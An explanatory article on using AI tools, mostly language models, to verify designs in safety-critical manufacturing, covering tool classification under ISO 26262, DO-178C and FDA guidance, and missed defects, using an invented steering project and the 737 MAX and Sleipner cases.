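# AI-assisted design verification in safety-critical manufacturing: how it fails and how people review it

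## Design verification and the AI tools now used in it

Design verification is the work of showing, by analysis, inspection or test, that a design meets its requirements. A requirement is a written statement of what a product must do or withstand, such as how quickly a motor must shut off after a fault or how much heat a circuit board must survive. Makers of cars, aircraft, medical devices and drugs put great effort into this work because a design mistake can injure people and is repeated in every unit built from the design. For decades engineers verified designs by reading documents, running simulations and testing prototypes. They now give part of the reading and some of the judging to AI tools. Most of these tools are built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can process and produce technical documents. Others classify images. From here on,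 "checker" means any software, AI-based or not, that judges whether a design, document or part meets a requirement.

### Requirements, from the vehicle down to the part

Electric power steering is a convenient example because there is a long public analysis of it, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. When the driver turns the wheel, a sensor measures the twisting force (torque). A control module uses that measurement and the vehicle's speed to calculate how much help the driver needs, then commands a motor to add torque to the steering column. The column still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels mechanically, so if the motor stops working, the driver can still steer with more effort. A motor that turns the column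 without a command is far more dangerous.

The requirements start from that danger. Becker and colleagues set four safety goals for the whole vehicle, the first being that the system must prevent unintended self-steering in any direction under all operating conditions. An engineer can't design a circuit from that sentence alone, so they broke the four goals down into 125 requirements for the system and its components, including 41 for the control module. One of the 41 calls for periodic checks of the steering algorithm. Another says that if a fault leaves the module unable to control the steering assistance, the system must switch all assistance off within a set time and turn on a red warning light. Some manufacturers set this limit at 100 milliseconds, but the requirement has "TBD" in place of a number because the study wasn't about a particular car. A manufacturer has to fill in the number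 and then specify the design in more detail, including which circuit cuts the current and how much of that time the software may use.

JTEKT, a steering maker, draws the process as a V. The left arm runs down from safety goals through the system to hardware and software, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the sub-system, the system and the vehicle. Developers of infusion pumps and aircraft actuators work down through similar levels under their own standards.

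Verification is easy to confuse with validation, which means showing that the product serves its intended use. NASA's systems engineering handbook says, roughly, that verification shows whether engineers built the product right, and validation shows whether they built the right product. Suppose the requirement allows 100 milliseconds for switching off the motor, and a bench test measures 80. The controller passes verification, but if a driver at motorway speed can only recover when the motor stops within 50 milliseconds, the car is still unsafe. Finding that out would take validation, perhaps with drivers on a test track. Engineers can also validate the requirement itself. *System Validation*, a page in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, describes this as making sure that the requirement correctly translates what the stakeholders need. Most of the AI tools described below take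 the requirement as given.

NASA lists four methods of verification. Analysis uses models and calculations to predict whether the design will meet its requirements. Demonstration shows the product in use, without detailed measurement. Inspection is visual examination of the product or of drawings and documents. Testing produces measured data under controlled conditions and uses the most resources. The AI tools mostly do analysis and inspection, much of which engineers can carry out before the product is built.

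### Hazard analysis and FMEA

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a product could cause harm. In one of their two methods, Becker and colleagues listed 27 functions of the steering system and applied seven guidewords to each, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". This gave 150 malfunctions, of which 91 could lead to a hazard for the vehicle. They merged these results with those of the second method and an industry example to get four hazards, then rated each under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The analyst rates how severe the injuries would be, how often the driving situation occurs (exposure) and how well the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest; below A, ordinary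 quality management is enough. Unintended sideways motion in heavy traffic at 100 to 130 km/h got the worst rating on all three counts, which made it ASIL D. Too little steering response on a busy country road got the same severity and exposure ratings but a controllability rating one step milder, which made it ASIL C. The analyst's judgement enters only through the three ratings, and a one-step difference in one of them changes how strictly engineers must develop the part.

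Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts, using a table to list how each part can fail, the effect of the failure and how the design controls it. In one row of the steering study's table, the control module commands too much torque from the motor. One possible cause is a fault in the algorithm that calculates the command. The effect is that the car moves sideways when it should not, and the safeguard is a layered monitoring scheme. A complete FMEA also scores how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is, and how likely the existing controls are to detect it. Becker and colleagues left out the last two scores because they had no actual design to score, but they still identified 94 failure modes and 607 potential faults. If a firm lists an AI checker among its controls, the reliability of its detection score depends on how well the firm knows how much the checker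 misses.

### Why firms want the tools

On 29 October 2026 FORVIA, a large French maker of car parts, and the software company Raiqon announced a partnership to apply AI to requirements. EconoTimes reported in *FORVIA and Raiqon Partner to Apply AI to Automotive Engineering* that, according to FORVIA, its most complex programmes can involve up to 15,000 individual technical requirements. If each takes ten minutes to read, reading all 15,000 once would take 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one engineer's working time, and requirements change throughout a project. Finding contradictions is harder because it means comparing requirements with each other, and 15,000 requirements form about 112 million pairs, too many for any team to compare by hand.

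The joint system connects to IBM DOORS, the database in which FORVIA keeps its requirements. It is meant to inspect requirements, find similar ones, draw on engineers' earlier assessments, detect inconsistencies and create missing links. Reusing assessments probably saves a lot of work, since engineers don't have to assess a requirement from scratch when it closely resembles an old one. It also creates an obvious risk of error, because two nearly identical requirements can differ in the one number that matters.

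The other motive is cost. According to Reuters, Patrick Koller, FORVIA's previous chief executive, told journalists that the company wanted to halve its research and development costs by 2028, mainly through generative AI. He said that a firm which did not do so would be "out of the game" within three to five years. As EconoTimes pointed out, the October announcement gave no figures for time saved, number of users or cost, and no schedule for wider rollout. The announcement is therefore good evidence of what firms want from the tools, but it does not show whether they achieve savings on that scale.

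### The kinds of tool

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) sorts the uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how autonomously the model works, how great the impact is, and how observable the resulting artifact is. These distinctions help with the six kinds of tool below, two of which need not involve a language model.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
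| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checker of requirement wording | The text of the requirements | Flags on vague, untestable or conflicting sentences | The requirements engineer, who rewrites them |
| Tool that links requirements to tests | Requirements, test cases and other project documents | Proposed links, and a list of requirements without a test | The test engineer, who accepts or rejects links and writes missing tests |
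| Language model that judges a design or code | A requirement and the design document, circuit or code | A verdict of met or not met, usually with reasons | The design engineer, who fixes what the tool flags |
| Drafter of hazard analyses | A description of the system and the situation | Draft hazards, risk ratings, safety goals or FMEA rows | The safety engineer, who corrects and approves the draft |
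| Agent that edits CAD (computer-aided design) models | An instruction and the existing model | A changed model | The designer, who accepts the change and repeats the affected checks |
| Camera inspection | Images of a manufactured part | Pass or reject, often with the suspect area marked | A line operator, or a machine that diverts the part |

Wording checkers have the most limited scope of these tools. They should flag "The system shall respond quickly to a fault", because no test can settle what "quickly" means, and they should also flag the "TBD" in the steering study. An engineer can see in seconds whether such a flag is right. However, these checkers don't catch a wrong number in a clear, testable requirement.

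Linking tools handle traceability, the record of which test or part of the design corresponds to which requirement. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) tried two large models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on this task in a case study that grew out of work with Huawei. Smaller models had proved impractical on the long, mixed documents in preliminary trials. Performance ranged from moderate to high across the five requirements tasks in their two studies, and no single model was best at all of them. The documents came from software projects, so the results apply only loosely to steering or infusion pumps. Related tools also write missing tests. Fraunhofer IESE's *Reliable and efficient quality assurance with FERAL* describes using a language model to derive test cases from requirements, because the expertise of test engineers makes the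 manual work expensive. A link establishes only that a test on the right subject exists, and that test may still be poor.

A language model that judges whether a design meets a requirement is doing the central task of verification. Some firms use one tool for both design and evaluation. According to S&P Global, the car-parts maker Valeo has a generative AI planning tool that proposes electronic architectures and evaluates the alternatives against Valeo's engineering standards. This is fast, but if the proposing and evaluating parts shared a wrong assumption, they would not disagree about it. Language models also have a known weakness with long inputs, described in Marini and Krus (2026), *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models*: they use material in the middle less reliably than material near the ends. A clause halfway through a 400-page specification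 could therefore count for too little in the verdict, and the verdict would be worded no less confidently. Marini and Krus found no studies of how large this effect is in systems engineering, and they regard careful review of the output as necessary.

Some AI tools draft the hazard analyses described earlier. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 industrial cases, all about a car that drives off or accelerates without a command. The models received facts such as the manoeuvre, road layout, weather and speeds, and had to produce the hazardous event, the people at risk, the three ratings and a safety goal. The nine models often described the hazard plausibly but rated the risk badly. The best score for the safety integrity level was 0.261, where 1 is perfect. Controllability, the rating that separated D from C in the steering example, was a main source of error. The ratings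 therefore need closer review than the description of the hazard, even when the draft reads well.

Unlike the other tools, agents that edit CAD models change the design. If an agent is told to thicken a bracket by two millimetres, the thicker bracket may now touch a cable or exceed a weight limit. Earlier verification no longer covers the parts that changed. The designer therefore needs a reliable list of every change the agent made, including any that nobody requested.

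Camera inspection differs from the other tools because it checks individual parts instead of the design. On the steering controller, it might look for a bad solder joint. NASA similarly distinguishes verification, which a project performs once for a design however many units it builds, from acceptance, a smaller set of checks on each unit. A bad joint that a camera misses affects one car, while a flaw in the shut-off circuit that a design checker misses affects every car.

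### An invented project, and two kinds of error

The worked examples from here on share one project, and both the project and its numbers are invented. A supplier is designing a controller for electric power steering. The controller has 2,000 safety requirements, far more than the 125 in the public steering study, which stopped before any detailed design, and far fewer than FORVIA's 15,000 for its most complex programmes. Of the 2,000 requirements, 200 are of the highest severity, meaning that a violation could kill someone. The current design does not meet 40 of the 2,000. In a real project nobody would know about these 40, but fixing the number here makes it possible to count how many a tool or a person misses.

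A miss is a real defect that a checker or reviewer passes, and a false alarm is a sound item that a checker flags as defective. Suppose the supplier runs a language model over all 2,000 requirements and it flags 90, of which 30 are real defects and 60 are false alarms. Engineers open all 90. The false alarms waste their time and may annoy them, but someone who can recognise a false alarm looks at each one.

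The other 10 defects are among the 1,910 passes. The results show them the same way as the 1,900 requirements that the design does meet, so nobody is assigned to check them. To find them, someone would have to redo the reading that the supplier bought the tool to avoid, and would find an average of one defect per 191 requirements. Otherwise they stay hidden until a later test, a crash or a customer's complaint exposes them. The supplier therefore learns about false alarms through ordinary work but has to do extra work to find misses early, which biases decisions about the tool toward reducing false alarms. If engineers complain about 60 false alarms, someone will make the checker less sensitive. If that change also raises the number of misses from 10 to 15, the engineers will see only a shorter list of flags.

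## Deciding what an AI tool may check without a person checking again

The ten missed defects in the steering project are dangerous because nobody rereads the items the checker passed. The supplier can decide whether a person will review those items before it starts using the checker. Safety standards already require this kind of decision, called tool classification, for ordinary engineering software such as compilers and test programs. The classification determines how much tool qualification the firm needs, meaning documented evidence that engineers can trust the tool for a stated use in safety-related development.

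### The procedure

ISO 26262, the car standard behind the ASIL ratings, specifies what a tool evaluation must contain but leaves the procedure mostly open. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe one that they applied to all the development tools behind a product family at a car-parts supplier. They wrote for the first edition of the standard, but the logic hasn't changed. It comes down to four steps:

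1. List each use of the tool: who uses it, when, and for what. A language model that drafts tests and also judges requirements has two uses and needs two classifications.
2. For each use, work out what happens if the tool errs. Could the error put a safety-related fault into the product, or let an existing fault go undetected?
3. For each possible error, find the step in the existing process that would catch or prevent it, and estimate how reliably it would do so.
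4. Use the answers to set how much evidence the tool needs before anyone relies on it.

One example is a program that compresses product files into an archive for release. The program might corrupt a file, so an engineer can unpack the archive and have a second program compare every file with the original. This check is complete, takes little effort, and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Checks on a language model's verdicts are rarely as good.

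Wildmoser and colleagues list the possible errors by applying guidewords to the tool's output, much as the hazard analysis applied them to the steering system. For a checker's list of flags, "too few" means a miss and "too many" means a false alarm. "Wrong" might mean a flag on the right requirement with a mistaken reason, which leads the engineer to fix the wrong thing. Each description must be specific enough to match with a check that could catch the error. "The tool misses a defect" is too vague, because a bench test may expose a missing shut-off function but probably won't expose a contradiction between two requirements that nobody tests together.

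### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

Clause 11 of Part 8 turns the second and third steps into ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if there is an argument that the tool can neither introduce a safety-related fault nor fail to detect one, and TI2 in all other cases. Tool error detection is TD1 if the firm has high confidence that its process will prevent or detect the tool's errors, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. The two ratings give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

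| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (all other cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TI1 (no possible impact) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (possible impact) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, but one at TCL2 or TCL3 does. The level depends on how a particular project uses the tool, so the same program can be TCL1 in one firm and TCL3 in another. For this reason, *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a post by Siemens, which sells chip-design software, objects to advertisements that say a tool has "achieved" a level.

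Checkers almost always get TI2 because they are meant to detect faults and can miss them. The overall classification then depends on the detection rating, which reflects whether the rest of the process would catch the checker's errors. The standard does not define "high" or "medium" confidence numerically.

When a use comes out at TCL2 or TCL3, the standard offers four methods of qualification:

- Increased confidence from use: the firm shows from records that the tool has worked reliably for the same purpose under comparable conditions.
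- Evaluation of the tool's development process: an assessor examines how the developer built it.
- Validation of the tool: the firm or the vendor tests it against the requirements for its intended use.
- Development in accordance with a safety standard: the developer built the tool under rules like those for safety-related software.

The standard recommends each method more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. At TCL3 and ASIL D, the level of the self-steering hazard, it highly recommends two methods, validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard, and recommends the other two less strongly. Siemens chose validation for its own tools, arguing that an audited process is only indirect evidence because people don't always follow it.

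### Industrial equipment, aviation and medical devices

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, classifies software tools by how they can affect the running code. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the code. T2 tools support testing or verification, so an error in one can leave a defect hidden but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that ends up in the code, and they need the most evidence. A language model that judges designs fits T2 whether or not a person rechecks the designs it passes, so its class doesn't separate the safer uses from the dangerous ones.

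In aviation, DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, determines whether a tool needs qualification and at what level, and its companion DO-330 sets out the evidence for each level. The level depends on the tool's potential impact and on how critical the software is (Tan, 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*). A tool needs no qualification if people fully verify its output by the usual means. A tool that could miss an error but not introduce one normally gets TQL-5, the lightest of five levels. For the two most critical levels of software, however, it needs TQL-4 if the firm also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other check. TQL-4 also calls for evidence from the tool's own development. For example, a firm might use a program to search source code for arithmetic overflows, then cite the clean result as its reason for skipping certain tests of the running software.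 An overflow that the program misses then has one fewer chance of being found.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance for medical devices, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, on 3 February 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it explicitly applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning tools. A software function poses a "high process risk" when its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The firm has to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even if they aren't likely. A low error rate is therefore not enough to make an AI inspector low-risk, because an occasional missed defect is still foreseeable.

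The FDA explains the test with two versions of a system that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. In the first version, a qualified person checks the materials before use. If the system delivers the wrong ones, that person should reject them, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. The second version also checks the materials itself, and no person checks them before use. A mix-up could reach the product, so the manufacturer rates the risk as high.

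The rating affects how the manufacturer tests the software. When the process risk is high, the testing effort should match the harm that the device could do to a patient, and the manufacturer might write test cases with expected results and record the outcome of each. When the risk is lower, a tester may explore the software and note what goes wrong. The FDA also lets manufacturers reduce the effort if other controls, such as later inspection, would catch the problem. It lists software that determines whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review as an example of a function that is generally high-risk. Many AI cameras on production lines fit this description.

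The guidance covers software used in production and in the quality management system, but gives no recommendations for verifying the device's own software functions. An infusion pump maker could apply it to a camera that inspects the pump's housing, but would need other FDA guidance to verify the software that controls the dose.

### Three uses in the steering project

Suppose the steering supplier wants to use one language model in three ways. A reasonable first classification under ISO 26262 would be:

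| Use | Error that matters | What would catch it | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting test descriptions, which a test engineer edits | The test omits a condition, and a faulty controller passes | The engineer's comparison of the draft with the requirement | TI2, TD2: TCL2 |
| Flagging doubtful requirements, while an engineer still reads all 2,000 | The tool misses a defect | The engineer's own reading | TI2, TD1: TCL1 |
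| Passing requirements that nobody reads again | The tool misses a defect | Some later tests, perhaps | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |

A poorly drafted test can let faults through, which is a reason not to rate drafting TI1 even though the model decides nothing. If the draft measures the motor's shut-off time only at room temperature, a controller that is too slow at minus 40 degrees passes. A test engineer will probably notice a wrong number in the draft, but a missing condition is harder to notice. The supplier could improve the rating with a fixed list of conditions, such as temperature, voltage and vehicle speed, that every test must cover. A simple program could then reject any draft with an empty field, though the engineer would still have to judge whether the entries make sense.

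When the tool is used for flagging, its classification depends on what the engineer does with the 1,910 requirements it passes. If the engineer still reads them all as carefully as before, the tool adds a second check, and the supplier can argue for TCL1. If the engineer reads only the 90 flagged requirements, the supplier is in effect accepting the other 1,910 without human review, even if the procedure calls this flagging.

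The supplier has a strong reason to leave the tool's passes unread. At ten minutes per requirement, reading all 1,910 would take about 318 hours, or roughly eight working weeks. If engineers read them all, the tool may still find additional defects, but it saves none of this time. Skipping the reading saves the eight weeks, but the supplier then needs to qualify the tool, because some of the requirements are ASIL D and no later step can be relied on to catch a defect the tool misses. Later tests offer little protection where engineers derive them from the same faulty requirement.

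A sensible compromise would be to have an engineer check the tool's passes on the highest-severity requirements and rely on the tool alone for the rest. One in ten of the project's requirements is of the highest severity, so if the tool flags requirements at the same rate across severity levels, about 191 of the passes are for those requirements. An engineer can read them in 32 hours. The supplier would still have to qualify the tool for the other 1,719 passes, but some of the less severe requirements carry a lower ASIL or none, and for those the supplier can provide less evidence.

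### When the safeguard is a person

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a real tool close to the flagging use. Di Miscio and Saracino work at the chip maker NVIDIA, and their tool reviews the software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. It checks whether each requirement is correct, complete, consistent with the others and properly broken down, but it can't edit anything. They divide its work into eight phases, from start-up to storing the results, and the language model dominates only one of them. This lets them treat a corrupted input file separately from a wrong judgement by the model. They also tune the tool to miss as few problems as possible, accepting more false alarms. This counters the pressure to make a checker less sensitive when its false alarms annoy engineers.

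They expect the tool to be rated TI2 for impact and TD1 for error detection, which gives it a tool confidence level of TCL1. The detection rating depends on measures inside the tool, checks on its inputs and outputs, safeguards in the workflow and later activities. They add that the tool "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate, and they propose arguing in the safety file that people reviewed the requirements with the tool's help.

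This is a careful design, but the argument for the tool weakens the case for relying on human review as a safeguard. Di Miscio and Saracino justify the tool by pointing out that a large project has tens of millions of pairs of documents to compare, and that manual review alone would take tens of thousands of engineering days. If so, human reviewers can't be the safeguard against contradictions the tool misses among those pairs, because they will never make most of the comparisons. Nobody would have made them without the tool either, so a miss leaves the firm no worse off than before, provided engineers still do all the reading they did previously. Once they do less of it because the tool has already checked the documents, the detection rating loses part of its basis. The presentation itself lists automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, in place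 of one's own search) among the risks of AI reviewers.

The human check in the restocking example is a better safeguard because the person can compare the actual goods with the order and see that they are wrong, whatever the system reported. An engineer who reviews a model's verdict usually has only the text that the model had, plus a plausible explanation of why the requirement is fine, and so is much more likely to be misled by the tool's mistake. Research on automation bias gives further reason to doubt the engineer's review.

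A supplier that claims TD1 because of a human check should therefore show that the check works. The reviewer's signature is weak evidence because, as Tan notes, recorded human acceptance doesn't establish that the accepted item is correct. A more convincing test would be to give engineers requirements with known defects, including some that the tool has passed, and count how many they find under normal working conditions. If they found only five of the ten defects that the tool missed in the steering project, it would be hard to call the confidence "high". The use would then move to TCL2 or TCL3, and the tool would need qualification.

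Validas, a German firm that qualifies tools, similarly warns in *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* that TCL1 is no "free pass". It often depends on a high chance of detecting errors, so users have to be especially vigilant. Siemens considers the detection rating subjective and thinks a vendor can seldom justify TD1 without substantial evidence. It also warns that if a certificate is based on a particular sequence of tools and checks, even a slight departure from it voids the certificate. The same reasoning applies to a human check. If the steering supplier cancels the full reading six months into the project to meet a deadline, it has to classify the tool again, even though the software has not changed.

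### Whether the old rules fit language models

Some engineers think the existing rules can't accommodate these tools at all. Charrier (2026), who works for Wind River, a maker of operating systems for aircraft and other equipment, made this case in *AI-Based Tooling* at a London workshop of ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. He argued that qualification assumes a tool behaves predictably, whereas an AI tool's output is always an approximation. He also asked whether anyone can estimate how many misses and false alarms to expect, or explain how the tool reached a decision. He concluded that a person has to stay involved until the qualification standards change. ELISA's account of the workshop described the working assumption as using AI but claiming no credit for its output, meaning that a firm could let a model look for defects but couldn't count a clean result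 toward certification.

The opposing view is that classification never required a deterministic tool. The engineering consultancy LHP says clause 11 is the right framework for AI if firms determine the confidence level for each workflow instead of assuming TCL1. Tan would decide separately for each unit of work. In some units a person accepts or rejects the AI's output, in others a conventional program checks it, and some should involve no AI.

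Tan tried this on the structural analysis of a wing spar, divided into 17 units. An AI wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry, and the result passed all 23 of conventional software's fixed checks at the first attempt. Established software calculated the stresses. Tan had decided beforehand what evidence would show that the values had settled as the calculation grid became finer. Where that evidence fell short, an engineer had to judge the result, even if the stresses looked favourable. Tan developed the method and ran this single case, so it shows only that the approach can work. Having the AI produce something that ordinary software can check does, however, avoid depending on a reviewer's attention. This suits geometry much better than judging whether a requirement is sensible.

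I'd say the reply succeeds for classification, while Charrier's objection has force at the next step.

Under Clause 11, a firm rates the consequences of a tool error and the chance of catching it, which it can do even for a tool whose output varies. If the result is TCL2 or TCL3, the firm must also choose a qualification method, which is harder. Confidence from use requires a long record with a comparable version, but providers replace their models every few months. Evaluating the development process requires access that a model provider may not give to a car-parts supplier, and development to a safety standard would have had to start before the provider trained the model.

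That leaves validation. A compiler processes a defined language, so testers can work through its features one by one. Nobody has a comparable specification of the sentences that a language model will judge correctly. If the steering supplier tests the model on 500 requirements with known answers, the supplier gets an error rate for requirements like those 500, which is useful but weaker than showing that the tool meets a specification. Freezing the model and its settings can make the output more repeatable, but the model may still make the same mistake every time, so repeatability isn't validation, as Tan points out.

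Updating a tool adds to the work of qualifying it. Under DO-330, a firm can reuse a qualification unchanged only if the tool's version, operating environment, operating requirements, life-cycle data and qualification level all stay the same, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). If the tool changes, the firm has to analyse which parts of the old evidence still hold. A supplier that uses a model over the internet needs at least a contract that fixes the version, because otherwise the model may change without the supplier knowing.

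### The draft rules for AI tools

A new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to fill part of this gap. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in May 2024. The project's scope includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project's entry from the German standards body DIN. Annex C covers how to classify and qualify AI tools.

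Validas' *Oscar Slotosch Leads Germany's Delegation for AI Tool Qualification* (2025) reported before an international meeting in June 2025 that there was no consensus on whether other standards should refer to the annex or whether the experts should revise it. A year later, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) still listed ISO 22440 as a draft and identified the annex as the part that matters for tools. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, had closed on 11 April 2026. Aviation's own document, ED-324/ARP6983, is planned for publication at the end of 2026. Tan describes it as a development process for machine-learning components, so it may be more useful for AI inside an aircraft than for AI that checks the design. For now, a car-parts supplier has to justify its AI checker under the current clause 11 and persuade its assessor that the people named as safeguards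 will catch what the checker misses.

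## Wrong requirements, and errors that pass every later check

As the 100-millisecond shut-off limit showed, a design can meet its requirement and still be dangerous, so even a checker that never makes a mistake can pass it. Tan distinguishes a sound checker, whose verdicts are right for the formal version of the requirement, from a faithful formal version, which captures everything the engineers meant. Even before the requirement is formalized, what the engineers wrote may not match what the product needs. Qualifying a tool gives evidence that it is sound, but doesn't show that anyone gave it the right requirement.

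### One wrong load limit in the steering project

Suppose one of the steering supplier's 2,000 requirements is that the controller must feed the motor 80 amperes for ten seconds without damage. The engineer who wrote it took the figure from measurements on a small car. The new car is heavier, and when its driver turns the wheels against a kerb, the motor needs 120 amperes. The supplier's circuit can carry 100 before its power transistors overheat. An overheated transistor can short-circuit the motor, which then resists the driver instead of helping.

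The language model compares the circuit's 100 amperes with the required 80 and correctly reports a pass with a 25% margin. This requirement isn't among the 40 that the design fails to meet, so even a checker that caught all 40 would pass it.

The supplier then has a model generate a test from the requirement. The test applies 80 amperes for ten seconds at three temperatures, and the controller passes. A safety engineer fills in the FMEA row for an overheated transistor. The effect is severe, but the engineer scores the cause as unlikely because of the 25% margin and detection as good because a test covers it. Those scores don't require a design change.

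The approval file now holds the requirement, a passed design check, a passed test and a reassuring FMEA row. The manager who signs it sees four documents that agree, but the last three use the number from the first. A tool that searches for inconsistencies finds none. To catch the error, somebody has to compare the 80 with something outside the file, such as a measurement on the new car or the memory of an engineer who has worked on heavy cars. Companies often haven't written such experience down.

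### Requirements that leave something out

A requirement can also be too vague to be right or wrong. If the requirement is only that the controller must withstand "the maximum steering load", the designer might assume a steady load while the test engineer assumes a one-second peak. A language model can use either reading without mentioning the other.

In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, do this interpreting by translating written requirements for nine Lockheed Martin aerospace systems into assertions, which are conditions that the code must satisfy. A conventional program then searched the code for violations. The combination reached 46.5% accuracy, comparable to an established NASA tool, with fewer false reports. The models sometimes misread a specification, and then even a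 rigorous search tests the wrong condition. As a safeguard, the model writes a readable intermediate version before the assertions, which an engineer can compare with the original requirement.

A missing requirement is harder to find because there is no sentence to flag and nothing to generate a test from. It also won't appear on a list of untested requirements. Engineers have to find it through hazard analysis or by testing the product in conditions nobody specified.

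### A change that does not reach the safety analysis

Even a correct analysis can go out of date. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The case did not involve AI. The software at its centre, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing originally designed it for tight turns at high speed, then made it more powerful during flight tests in 2016, so that it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Indonesian accident investigators found that this was much more movement than the original safety assessment specified (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) described a US inspector general's timeline in which Boeing did not submit documents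 about the change.

The most detailed account of the paperwork is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The safety assessment covered Revision C of Boeing's requirements for the MCAS software, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

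The change also made the aircraft depend more on an assumption about pilots. Boeing assumed a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would move it a little over one degree in that time. Under the old limit of 0.6 degrees, the movement would have stopped by itself after about two seconds, before the pilot had to do anything. Under the new limit it could continue for about nine. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no studies to support the guidance and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer. Like the 80 amperes, the four seconds was a precise number engineers had carried over from other conditions.

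Boeing deliberately left the analysis unchanged when it added low speeds, because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. A separate analysis of combined failures examined only the worst case for the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives false readings. Boeing already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not update this analysis when it introduced MCAS. The analysis therefore never covered false readings from one sensor alone, which could now set off MCAS.

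Boeing also reused parts of the previous 737's safety assessment for the 737 MAX without enough evaluation, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had it. They also kept the old assumptions about how pilots would respond to a false sensor reading, although MCAS had changed what the pilots would face. A tool that reuses old assessments for similar requirements, like FORVIA's, could lead to the same mistake even when the wording matches exactly, because a requirement can omit something that has changed. The 80-ampere requirement, for example, doesn't mention the weight of the car.

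The outdated assessment was one of several causes. The Indonesian investigators also faulted the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a firm that supplied a component. The DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Department of Transportation, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limits in this process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

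### When the second check depends on the first

Errors can also spread when the same model both writes and checks a test. If a model takes "80 amperes for ten seconds" to mean a brief peak at any point within ten seconds, it may write a test with a brief peak. When the supplier asks the same model whether the test covers the requirement, it may well answer yes because it misreads the sentence the same way. Starting a new conversation removes the memory of the first answer, but the model still has the tendencies that produced the misreading.

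*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that drafts hazard analyses and checks its own output. A conventional program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, so the language model can't skip one unnoticed. Eight fixed checks then look for problems like vague wording, broken links and references to unverified standards. If any check finds an error, the tool blocks export of the report unless an engineer gives a reason. These controls are more reliable because they don't depend on the model to assess its own work. But they mostly test form, so an analysis built around 80 amperes could pass all eight checks.

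Human checks can also depend on a tool's error, as they did in the 1991 loss of the Sleipner A platform, which did not involve AI either. On 23 August engineers were lowering the platform's concrete base into a Norwegian fjord when a wall cracked, and the structure sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the loss cost about $700 million. The wall was part of a tricell, a small triangular space between larger hollow cells, and had to withstand the pressure of the water that filled that space. The designers had used finite element software, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the owner's investigation found that the calculated shear forces, which push one slice of a wall sideways past the next, were 53% of the correct values in the failed area. SINTEF,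 the research organisation that advised the investigators, traced the error to an inaccurate model of the tricell.

The engineers did check some results by hand. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000), whose writers include two professors the design firm hired after the accident, explains why this didn't help. The software examined several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check. It left out the ends of the tricell walls because one part of the analysis had understated the force there and another had overstated the walls' strength. According to the design calculation, the wall should have held until the water pressure reached the equivalent of a 120-metre column, but it failed at about 65 metres. The firm's expensive, formal quality assurance also missed the error. The steering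 supplier's engineers can miss errors in the same way if they read only the 90 flagged requirements.

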